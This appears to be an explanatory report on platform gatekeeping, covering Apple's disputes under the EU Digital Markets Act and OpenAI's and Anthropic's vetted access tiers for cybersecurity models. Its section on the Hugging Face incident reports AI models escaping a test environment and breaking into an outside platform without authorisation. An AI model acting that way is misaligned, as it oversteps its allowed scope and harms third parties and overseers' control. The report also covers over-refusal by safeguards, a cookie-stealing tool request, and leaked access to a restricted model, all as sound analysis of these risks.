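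Apple (2025) asked the EU to repeal the Digital Markets Act or, failing that, to give enforcement to an independent agency and involve data-protection and cybersecurity authorities. Its two most concrete examples of the law's privacy risks were notifications and Wi-Fi. Notifications can contain private messages, medical alerts and login codes, and Apple said other companies would receive content that Apple itself can't see. A list of saved Wi-Fi networks might reveal that someone had been to a particular hospital or hotel.

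The Commission denies that it is asking for weaker protection. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nothing in the law requires companies to lower their privacy or security standards, according to an article reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

Apple has challenged the law in two rounds of litigation before the EU's General Court. In the first, it contested its designation as a gatekeeper and argued that the interoperability duty in Article 6(7) was unlawful. The court dismissed its actions on 8 July 2026. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital services* (2026) explains that Article 6(7) was not the legal basis for the designation, so Apple couldn't challenge that article in that case. The judges therefore didn't decide whether the duty is proportionate or whether Apple's security concerns are justified.

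Those questions arise in the second round, in which Apple is challenging both March 2025 decisions. Apple argues that Article 6(7) violates its fundamental rights and that the Commission exceeded its powers. The Commission answers that the measures don't give developers Apple's source code or let them copy its technology. In May 2026 the court allowed the FSFE to support the Commission. ACT, an association of app companies, has also won permission to intervene in litigation over the DMA. It says the Commission's reading of Article 6(7) would open private information to "bad actors". Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple provided more than half of ACT's funding.

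The court had not yet ruled on these challenges when it decided the first round. The first round took over two and a half years, and at the same pace a ruling on the second round would come in early 2028. Apple has to comply in the meantime, because challenging a decision in the EU courts doesn't suspend it unless the judges order a suspension.

### Epic's developer account

Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, lost its original Apple developer account in 2020. Epic had hidden its own payment option in an update that passed App Review, then switched it on in breach of Apple's rules. In early 2024 Apple accepted a new account from Epic's Swedish subsidiary, which planned to use the DMA to open a rival app store on iPhones.

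On 23 February, Phil Schiller, the Apple executive in charge of the App Store, asked Tim Sweeney, Epic's chief executive, why Apple should trust Epic this time. Sweeney promised that Epic would follow the rules. Apple closed the account on 2 March. Its lawyers called Epic "verifiably untrustworthy" and cited Sweeney's public attacks on Apple's policies, including its plans for complying with the DMA.

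Epic published the correspondence on 6 March, and the Commission asked Apple to explain itself. On 8 March, a day after its DMA obligations took effect, Apple agreed to restore the account. Apple said Epic had committed to following the rules, although Sweeney had already promised this in February.

Apple had good reason to be wary of a company that had deliberately hidden code from its reviewers. Public criticism is a much worse reason to close an account, because it has no bearing on whether an app is safe and punishing it would discourage other developers from complaining. The timing suggests that the Commission's questions helped, as press coverage probably did for Nextcloud. Most developers who lose an account can't expect either kind of help within a week.

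### Rights to reasons, notice and complaint

EU law gives businesses some protection that doesn't depend on publicity. The main rules are in the Platform-to-Business Regulation (Regulation 2019/1150), which protects EU businesses that reach consumers through services such as app stores. The Digital Services Act (Regulation 2022/2065) adds rights for anyone whose content or account a platform restricts because it considers the content illegal or against its terms.

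| Law and article | What a business is entitled to |
|---|---|
| Regulation 2019/1150, Article 4(1) | Reasons by the time a platform restricts or suspends one of its products |
| Regulation 2019/1150, Article 4(2) | Reasons at least 30 days before the platform ends its whole service |
| Regulation 2019/1150, Article 11 | A free internal complaint process, except at small platforms |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Specific reasons for removing content or suspending an account |
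| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | A free complaint that software alone may not decide |
| Digital Services Act, Article 21 | An outside dispute body, whose decision isn't binding |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 6(12) | Fair conditions of access to a gatekeeper's app store, and a way to settle disputes |

The reasons a platform gives must refer to the facts of the case, so a link to a general policy isn't enough. The 30-day notice requirement has exceptions, including for a business that has repeatedly broken the platform's terms. Without such an exception, a developer caught spreading malware could keep doing it for a month. Apple gave Epic reasons but not 30 days' notice. The Commission said it would consider whether Apple had complied with both regulations, but Apple restored the account before anyone tested the point in court.

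These rights mostly help a business that already has access. Newton Mail, which lost its default-mail entitlement, could argue that Apple had restricted its app and owed it an explanation. The start-up that Apple refused Family Controls has a weaker argument, because Apple took nothing away from it. The March 2025 decision on requests partly fills this gap by requiring Apple to give reasons for a first refusal, but only for requests under Article 6(7).

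In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing Regulation 2019/1150 because newer laws overlap with it, though the proposal would keep some provisions for a transition period.

### How far the security argument holds

Apple's argument is strongest for notifications. A watch has to receive a message to display it, and Apple can't control what the watch's maker does with the copy. The user may agree to this, but the sender hasn't. Facebook's research app shows the worry is realistic. The exception in Article 6(7) fits this risk poorly because it protects the phone's integrity, and the phone would be working as designed. Data-protection law still applies to the watch's maker, but a regulator would usually act only after the data had been misused.

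The Commission's rules reduce the danger but don't remove it. Users must be able to choose which notifications appear on another company's device, so they can exclude those from their bank or doctor. For Wi-Fi, Apple may apply the same permissions as it does for its own devices. The first information it had to share was a network's name, password and security settings, and whether the network is hidden. This doesn't include the dates of visits, so calling it a location history is an overstatement, but a network name, such as a clinic's, can reveal a lot by itself.

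For several other functions, the security argument is weak. Headphones don't need to read anyone's messages to switch from a computer to a phone, and a simpler pairing process can still require the user's consent. Apple could also set security standards for all manufacturers and test their products against them. That would cost more than refusing everyone, but it would exclude careless manufacturers without excluding careful ones.

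Comparing fraud on rival wallets in Europe with fraud on Apple Pay, among similar customers, would test Apple's claims about the payment chip. If the rival wallets have clearly more fraud, Apple's caution will look justified. If not, Apple's users went without a choice of wallet for almost ten years for little gain in safety.

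## OpenAI's access tiers for cybersecurity work

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on some general-purpose models, and both individuals and organisations can apply for it. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained for security work, and only organisations can apply.

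### From the pilot to Daybreak

The pilot began alongside GPT‑5.3‑Codex, a programming model that could work alone for hours or days. OpenAI expected many models with strong hacking skills to appear soon, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run beyond their maker's control. It wanted defenders to get its best models first. Individuals could verify their identity so that the models refused fewer of their requests, and security teams could ask to join an invitation-only group with more permissive models.

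Individuals verified their identity with a photo of a government ID, which a company called Persona processes, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. Companies applied through their OpenAI account representative, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026).

In April, OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a model trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without the source code. Only customers in the highest of several new tiers could use it. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promised to use "clear, objective criteria", such as identity checks, to decide who gets the stronger capabilities, and to automate these decisions over time. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber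 tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

GPT‑5.5‑Cyber followed in May as a preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI said it was meant to be more permissive than the ordinary GPT‑5.5, but not much more capable. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models had to switch on Advanced Account Security, which replaces passwords with sign-in methods that are hard to steal. Approved accounts are tempting targets because a thief who takes one over avoids the vetting.

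OpenAI released the full version of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber on 22 June (OpenAI, *Daybreak*, 2026). Four days later, it released GPT‑5.6 Sol only to customers the US government had approved, a process it said shouldn't become the long-term default (O'Brien, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026). OpenAI introduced Daybreak Blue, Daybreak Red and GPT‑5.6‑Cyber on 10 August. Customers who already had access to GPT‑5.5‑Cyber needed new approval for Daybreak Red.

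### Who may apply and what each tier opens

An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, use Advanced Account Security and own a physical security key, a small device that confirms a login. A passkey saved on a phone doesn't count. Applicants can start the identity check only after they meet these requirements. Daybreak isn't available in every region. OpenAI told existing users to get a key by 1 September, then moved the deadline to 1 October.

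Organisations apply through OpenAI's products. Any employee can start the application, but an administrator must submit it. Governments have a separate form. Individuals can't apply for Red, although OpenAI says some may have it as an exception.

The tiers open different models, and the arrangement at the end of November 2026 was as follows:

| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
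|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.5, GPT‑5.6 Sol, GPT‑6 Sol, GPT‑6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT‑6 Astra, GPT‑6.1 Sol, GPT‑6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with one exception | Fewer refusals |
| GPT‑6.2 Astra, GPT‑6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT‑5.5‑Cyber | No access | No access | Existing users only, until February 2027 through the API |
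| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT‑6 Cyber | No access | No access | Only with separate approval |

The exception is for Blue users whose organisation also has Red. They can get fewer refusals from the three models in that row.

Blue has fallen behind OpenAI's releases. An independent researcher with Blue access who uses GPT‑6.2 Astra gets the same safeguards as someone with no approval, and must use an older or smaller model to benefit from the approval. OpenAI has said it is working to reduce refusals on Astra for Blue users. Until it does, each new model that leaves Blue out makes an individual's approval less useful, even though OpenAI hasn't withdrawn anything.

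### Why GPT‑6 Cyber needs separate approval

OpenAI released GPT‑6 Cyber to a small group of Red customers on 5 November 2026. It plans to offer the model to all Red customers later, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

GPT‑6 Cyber's abilities are the obvious reason for caution. In OpenAI's tests, it wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system on most servers, compared with 166 for GPT‑5.6 Sol using the same testing software. GPT‑6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. OpenAI rates the model Critical for cybersecurity, the top level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for grading dangerous abilities. It rated GPT‑5.6‑Cyber one level lower, at High.

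But the rating can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI gave GPT‑6 Astra the same rating, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, and any Red customer can now use Astra with fewer refusals. OpenAI may treat GPT‑6 Cyber differently because it specializes in cybersecurity. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (Johnson, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Cyber beats Astra on most cybersecurity tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. Cyber's users must meet extra identity and account-security requirements, and OpenAI monitors the model more closely for rule violations.

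### How one grant works

Suppose that a bank's security team wants GPT‑5.6‑Cyber to test the bank's own systems. The bank already uses OpenAI's models for a customer-service chatbot. OpenAI describes the steps on its help pages:

1. The bank applies for Red. OpenAI approves it and emails the bank's administrator when access is ready.
2. An owner of the bank's OpenAI account opens a project for the security team and switches on Red. OpenAI doesn't allow this for the account's default project, and someone who manages only the one project can't do it. The change can take about 15 minutes.
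3. The security team's software connects with an API key, a secret code that belongs to that project.
4. Each request names the model, "gpt‑5.6‑cyber", and separately sets a field called "access_programs.cyber" to "daybreak_red".

Naming the tier in a request doesn't change which model is used, and a user can't gain access to a model just by naming it. If a request to a general-purpose model such as GPT‑6.1 Terra omits the tier, standard safeguards apply, even if the request comes from an approved project. Staff who use Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, instead turn the tier on with a switch that is off by default.

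Because the bank's chatbot runs in a separate project, the ordinary safeguards still apply if a customer tricks it into requesting an exploit. OpenAI could also withdraw Red without shutting down the chatbot. When Facebook misused its enterprise certificate, Apple couldn't revoke it without also disabling Facebook's ordinary staff apps, which depended on the same certificate.

The drawback is that an approved customer can still make several mistakes, such as using an old key or the wrong project. Apple's developers had the same trouble when an approval didn't match a provisioning profile. OpenAI's help pages also use Apple's word "entitlement" for permission to use a particular model. But OpenAI runs the models on computers it controls, so it can withdraw access without waiting for a customer to install an update.

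Requests to GPT‑6 Cyber must also come from an internet address on an approved list, so a stolen key is much less useful elsewhere. A project with zero data retention needs a setup called Private Safety Processing as well.

### Terms on sharing, false statements and liability

An organisation that applies accepts a contract in OpenAI's application form. It promises that its answers are true and that it will report any important change. Giving a false answer, or failing to tell OpenAI in writing that an answer is out of date, is a material breach, meaning one serious enough to justify strong remedies.

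Only the organisation's own staff who need the access may use it, and the organisation can't share or sell it without OpenAI's written consent. A testing firm may therefore use Daybreak on a client's systems if the client has authorised the work, but it can't let the client use Daybreak. The firm must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects anyone has misused the access.

OpenAI may suspend or end access "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. If somebody breaks the terms and a third party claims damages, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. The customer is also responsible for everything done with its approved accounts and keys, so it could plausibly have to pay for an attack by someone who stole a key. Government bodies are exempt from the duty to pay if the law prevents them from accepting it.

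The liability clause protects OpenAI more than the victim of an attack, but it gives customers a strong reason to supervise their staff, which OpenAI can't do for them. Unlimited liability is much harder on a three-person testing firm than on a bank.

OpenAI's data terms caused a dispute with individual users. In late October 2026, OpenAI told people using Blue on personal accounts that it would soon use their sessions to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share data. Some feared that OpenAI would train models on their work and then compete with them. Matin, whom Johnson describes as a safety lead at OpenAI, replied that users could still refuse to let OpenAI train on their work and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. Training and abuse prevention could overlap, however, because the classifiers that detect abuse are themselves AI models, which OpenAI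 might train on the same sessions.

### What the completion test measures

When Blue and Red appeared, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been complaining that the leading AI models refused too much. OpenAI designed its Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, a test of advanced requests, to measure such refusals.

GPT‑5.6‑Cyber completed 95.0% of the requests, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT‑5.6 Sol completed almost none, with or without Blue. The improvement over GPT‑5.5‑Cyber matters most to customers who already had that model. OpenAI had trained it mainly to be permissive, but researchers with access to it still met persistent refusals.

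OpenAI published one example of the difference, a request for a Mac program that bypasses the Keychain, where the Mac stores passwords, and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. A thief can use these cookies to get into someone's accounts without a password. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber answered the request, while GPT‑5.5‑Cyber and both versions of Sol refused. Nothing in the request indicates whose Mac the program is for or whether its owner has agreed.

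The test shows that GPT‑5.6‑Cyber will do nearly all of this work for whoever is using an approved account, so a high score is good only if OpenAI's vetting, account security and monitoring are effective. The test doesn't measure how often the model would help a thief who had taken over an account.

Sol did much better on OpenAI's tests of skill. In ExploitBench, a model must turn a flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into a full exploit. Sol under Blue performed best with the standard limit of 300 turns, ahead of GPT‑5.6‑Cyber. Sol also scored higher than GPT‑5.6‑Cyber on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to GPT‑5.6‑Cyber sometimes writing shorter reports.

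Sol refuses 98% of advanced requests but can win a contest in writing exploits, probably because it responds to how dangerous a request looks. ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw in a test environment, while a request to decrypt cookies looks like a request for a tool to steal data. If so, a Blue user may get useful help with one exploit and be refused help with another that is no harder to write.

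OpenAI's August announcement gave no completion rates for the more ordinary work that Blue is meant for. A defender choosing between the tiers would need those rates, preferably for each model, because Blue now makes no difference on the newest models.

### The Hugging Face incident

Reducing safeguards carries dangers besides misuse by customers. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal security test escaped their isolated environment and, without authorisation, broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that protect its public services.

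Vetting would not have prevented this, because the access holder was OpenAI itself and its purpose was legitimate. A vetted penetration tester could face the same problem if a model meant to attack one company's server moves on to someone else's. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had also seen models go beyond the boundaries of their tests. It attributed those incidents to a combination of the test arrangements and the models' growing abilities.

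The July incident happened in a test, so it doesn't show how often a Daybreak customer's model would exceed its scope. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber wasn't involved. OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that its production safeguards would have prevented the break-in. This is less reassuring for Daybreak customers than for the public, because approval removes some of those safeguards. How much protection these customers still have depends on which safeguard would have stopped the attack.

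When it launched Blue and Red, OpenAI acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from their own behaviour as well as from misuse. It urged customers to run the models away from sensitive systems and the open internet, and to specify which systems the models may access. It also strongly encouraged customers to use auto-review, a Codex setting that checks actions needing extra permissions before they happen and can block destructive ones. OpenAI didn't require auto-review, so a careless customer could still give a model too much freedom.

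OpenAI later tried to make the model itself more careful. Eric Wallace, an OpenAI researcher, told reporters that GPT‑6 Cyber's training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, to teach the model to follow instructions about what it may touch. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes staying within the scope researchers set as a main feature of the model. This training is worthwhile, but a customer still needs a barrier outside the model, because the incident began with models getting past the limits of a test.

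### The August withdrawals

In August 2026, five researchers told the news site TechCrunch that they had lost access to Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI told one of them that "this was an issue on our end" and asked those affected to verify their identity again, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*, which summarises TechCrunch's report. OpenAI had paused some model training over security concerns the same week, but SentiSense concluded that the evidence pointed to two separate decisions.

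OpenAI wrote on its help page that month that it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected Blue accounts, and it apologised for the error. Most likely, the process had approved some people without checking them properly, and OpenAI then removed them on purpose. If the fault had only cut off people who had passed, OpenAI could have restored their access. Instead, it told the affected users to apply again under its current requirements and warned that they might not be approved.

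Removing people OpenAI hadn't properly checked would be defensible, because an unchecked account could belong to an attacker. But an honest researcher in the middle of a project lost a tool despite doing nothing wrong. OpenAI could have reduced the disruption by setting a deadline for a new check, as it did when it introduced hardware keys. That would have let any attackers keep access for longer, so the right choice depends on how serious the fault was.

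According to the same page, verification "does not support retries or appeals". OpenAI's support staff couldn't override or explain a result. People who had received the email about the fault could apply again, but anyone else the system wrongly rejected had no published way to correct the mistake.

By mid-November, OpenAI had relaxed part of this rule. It had dropped the sentence about retries and appeals, and applicants could try again if the verification system offered another attempt. Support staff still couldn't override a decision or describe the checks behind it, and the page listed no appeal to anyone else. A second attempt helps someone whose photo was blurred, but it is much less useful to someone the system has mistaken for another person, because the same check may repeat the mistake.

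### How objective the criteria are

Some of OpenAI's criteria are as clear as it promised in April. Applicants can find out before they start whether their age, plan and security key qualify, and OpenAI names two models of key that it won't accept. A user who loses access after removing a key can learn why and fix the problem, but must pass the identity check again.

The identity check may also apply the same standard to everyone, but a rejected applicant can't tell whether it does. Some secrecy is reasonable, since forgers would benefit from knowing exactly which detail exposed a fake passport. OpenAI could still say whether the problem was an unreadable photo, a mismatched name or a security concern. Honest applicants would then know what to do next, and the information wouldn't help forgers much.

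Besides checking an applicant's identity, OpenAI judges the risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A company whose software protects thousands of customers can easily show that ability, but a small hospital that only wants to protect its own patients' records may find it harder. OpenAI did say in April that it wanted to serve legitimate defenders of every size.

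This judgement may be right, because an identity check can't show what someone plans to do with an exploit. Starting GPT‑6 Cyber with a few customers is also a sensible way to find problems before they spread. But OpenAI has to choose those customers, and the customers left out must defend themselves with weaker tools in the meantime. That choice is hard to reconcile with Matin's remark about winners and losers.

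Independent researchers have the strongest complaint, because they can't apply for Red without an organisation, even if they have a long record of finding and reporting serious flaws. OpenAI has given Red to some individuals as exceptions, but its help page doesn't explain how it chose them.

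## Anthropic's access tiers for cybersecurity work

At first, Anthropic chose which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model for finding and exploiting software flaws. Since October 2026, security workers have been able to apply for newer Mythos models through the Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier, and the US government takes part in reviews for the highest.

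### Project Glasswing

Anthropic named 11 partners when it launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and two security companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and it offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. Open-source maintainers could apply to join through a separate programme.

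Starting with these companies made sense because they can fix the flaws the model finds. Microsoft, for example, can fix a Windows flaw for every user, while anyone else can only report it and wait. But CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks also sell security products, so early access gave them an advantage over smaller competitors that Anthropic hadn't included.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. That brought the total to roughly 200, according to Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

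Anthropic chose the new partners by how much harm an attack on their code could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a reasonable way to ration access, but it leaves out organisations such as hospitals and town water companies, where an attack would be disastrous but affect far fewer people. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need the most advanced tools, and choosing that many one at a time would be impractical.

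The partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the flaws have so far been rated critical or high severity. Anthropic considers the partners' total an undercount because it comes from a survey of a limited number of them.

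These counts include flaws that have been found but not yet repaired. In June, Anthropic said the bottleneck had become verifying, disclosing and patching them. In October, when it announced further help for defenders, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. An attacker with a similar model may also find a flaw before anyone repairs it. Giving more defenders access will therefore help less if they can only add to the backlog of unrepaired flaws.

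### How outsiders reportedly reached Mythos Preview

On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter. According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), the group used the model regularly, but not for cybersecurity.

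*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that the group reached the model by using the access of one member, who worked for an Anthropic contractor, and guessing where the model was online. The guess drew on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor's environment. Anthropic's statement is consistent with Bloomberg's account but doesn't confirm it.

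David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen". He reasoned that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that each new partner made a leak more likely. That is a good reason to worry about expanding the programme, but this leak reportedly came through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so having fewer partners wouldn't have prevented it. Lindner also inferred that China must already have the model, which doesn't follow from what Bloomberg reported.

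The group reportedly still had access two weeks after the launch. Monitoring for dangerous requests would do little to catch people who make harmless ones. To find them, Anthropic would have to check who was using the model, much as Apple could have found Facebook's research app by checking whose phones it was on.

### From invitations to applications

When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it promised a second route to access. Later in April, it opened the Cyber Verification Program with Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview. Security professionals could apply free of charge for reduced safeguards on Opus and, later, on the smaller Sonnet models. The program had only one level of access, which did not include Mythos, and Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days.

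In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a security specialist who joined that month compared the programme to the checks that US banks must carry out on their customers. Banks confirm each customer's identity, learn the customer's normal activity and examine risky customers more closely. The comparison is useful, although a bank can at least see where a payment goes. The specialist also reported that Anthropic enforced one of its prohibitions only weakly after approving the account.

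In August, Anthropic began giving defenders the benefit of some of Mythos's capabilities without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harmful work. Someone who receives only a security alert or a suggested repair has much less opportunity to steer it.

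Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning code, works this way. A company with an Enterprise plan selects some of its own code to scan, and Mythos 5 returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs. The user can't ask Mythos 5 to write an exploit for one of them. Google's SMS Retriever limits phone apps in a similar way. Claude Security's protection is incomplete, since a list of flaws is valuable to an attacker who manages to scan someone else's code. Ownership is particularly hard to check for open-source code because it is easy to copy.

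On 6 October, Anthropic merged the two programmes, so the Cyber Verification Program now covers Mythos as well as Opus and Sonnet.

### Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access

Most programmers don't need any of the tiers. They can use Anthropic's public models to review code, repair known flaws and sort through security alerts. The tiers are for people whose work the safeguards would otherwise block. As of early December 2026, Anthropic described them as follows:

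| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised test attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
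| Evidence | Identity and a description of the work | Also proof of an established testing team or firm | Authority to test such systems, and details of work that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced every seven days | Also phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing connections, background checks | Also single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
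| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Defense Access granted to an individual covers only that person. On a Team plan, it covers every user, so a company that wants to give it only to its security staff needs an Enterprise plan or an API account, which connects the company's own software to Claude.

No tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system so that nobody can use it), physical damage, extortion or election interference. For example, a team with Specialized Access may look for a way into a power grid's control system, but it may not damage the equipment to show that an attack works. Anthropic also prohibits any request in which the user states a malicious purpose. Approval does not change the safeguards on other subjects, such as biology.

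Anthropic directs most operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, to Defense Access, because protecting a system rarely requires the most dangerous attack techniques. A company can qualify for Specialized Access only if its work requires it, which is similar to Google's test for phone permissions.

To get Red Team Access, a company's in-house testing team must show that the company runs a serious security programme, for example with an independent security certificate or a bug bounty scheme that is at least a year old. The team must name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report.

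Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check with a third party, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. However, it asks the organisation itself to attest that the security controls are in place. A false promise about background checks would be hard to detect. Apple had similar difficulty detecting a broken promise when Facebook misused its enterprise certificate.

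Anthropic's software can enforce some of the other controls. In Claude Console, where customers manage their API accounts, Red Team and Specialized Access work only if API keys are turned off. A stolen key lets a thief use the account until the key expires, so Anthropic recommends a system that identifies the customer's software without a long-lasting secret. From 15 December, Defense customers must also stop using API keys and must adopt a phishing-resistant login method. That is reasonable to ask of a security company, but it may be a nuisance for a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project.

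### How a small testing firm would apply

Suppose a two-year-old penetration-testing firm has six employees. It has no testing accreditation, no membership in FIRST (an international association of security teams), and no recent credit in CVE (the public catalogue of software flaws). A larger or better-known firm could use any one of these credentials as evidence for Red Team Access.

Without them, the small firm needs all of the following:

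- business registration that is at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months, with confidential details removed where necessary.

These conditions are demanding. A competent small firm could meet them, but one founded six months ago couldn't, however skilled its staff. The new firm's quickest way to get access might be to find and report a flaw in a published product, because one recent CVE credit in the firm's name can substitute for meeting all the other conditions.

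The firm applies through an Enterprise plan or an API account, and one administrator submits the form for everybody. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, Anthropic gives it that tier while considering the rest of the application. The testers can then analyse malware and confirm that reported flaws are real, but they can't yet develop attack tools under the reduced safeguards.

Once Anthropic approves Red Team Access, the administrator has to switch it on for a workspace, a separate part of the firm's account with its own users. The default workspace doesn't qualify. Only people on the team named in the application may join, and every administrator of the account counts towards the limit of 75. A firm of six is well under the limit, but if a large company exceeds it, all its workspaces lose access until it removes enough people.

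The firm still can't use its new access for most of its business. Its approval covers security work on its own code and systems, and independent work under a company's bug bounty program. Work for clients needs a separate approval, and this firm would need the one for a managed service, where its staff operate Claude and give the client only finished work that they have reviewed. The client may not give Claude instructions or see its unedited answers.

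In its application, the firm explains how the service runs and names a security contact and a company officer who takes responsibility. Anthropic aims to reply in about a week. It accepts these applications from organisations approved for any tier, so the firm could apply as soon as it had Defense Access. If the firm uses its reduced-safeguard access to test a client's systems before getting approval, Anthropic may remove it from the programme.

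OpenAI lets a testing firm use Daybreak on a client's systems if the client has authorised the work. Anthropic's extra approval gives it a chance to examine the service first, but the approval covers the service, not each client. Anthropic still depends on the firm to make sure that whoever orders a test has the right to do so. A criminal could pose as the owner of a company and hire an honest firm to break into it.

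Firms that sell software built on Claude face tighter rules. Anthropic accepts applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its unedited answers. It doesn't yet accept them for products that let customers prompt the model, because every customer would have nearly the same access as the firm without passing Anthropic's checks.

### Data retention in exchange for access

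Customers in the programme normally have to let Anthropic store their prompts and Claude's answers so that it can look for misuse. Even the highest tier has prohibited uses, and Anthropic warns approved customers that its safeguards may still block permitted work. *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, correctly says that security specialists accept closer monitoring in exchange for access, but it goes too far in saying that they get Claude "without its filters".

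Stored conversations may show whose system an exploit targets. But a tester's prompts may describe flaws that a client hasn't repaired, and anyone who stole the prompts would learn how to attack that client. The tester's firm may also have promised its clients not to let another company keep such information.

Organisations exempt from data retention for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can also use the Cyber Verification Program with zero data retention if they use it only for internal work. Products for customers must have retention switched on.

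Anthropic is also preparing a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse, according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026). Eligible organisations will be able to keep the data on cloud systems they control. Anthropic announced the system in September, but it was still not generally available in early December.

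Many companies use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of directly through Anthropic, and these conditions limit the programme on some of those platforms. Anthropic normally requires that a person be able to review the warnings its automated checks raise. Amazon Bedrock doesn't support this yet, so only organisations with a retention exemption can use the programme there. On Google's Agent Platform, a customer must turn on data sharing with Anthropic separately for each model and location.

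Oddly, the only customers on Bedrock who can get reduced safeguards are those whose conversations Anthropic doesn't have to keep. Anthropic may have good reason to trust these customers, but if an employee of an exempt organisation misused Claude, Anthropic would have less evidence for detecting or investigating the misuse.

### Complaints about wrongful blocking

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the conservative safeguards on the company's public models "block most cyber work". The safeguards also block some work that has little to do with attacks. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, a specialist describes asking Claude to look for interesting patterns in new settings for Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. Claude refused and displayed a link to the Cyber Verification Program, which approved the specialist a few days later.

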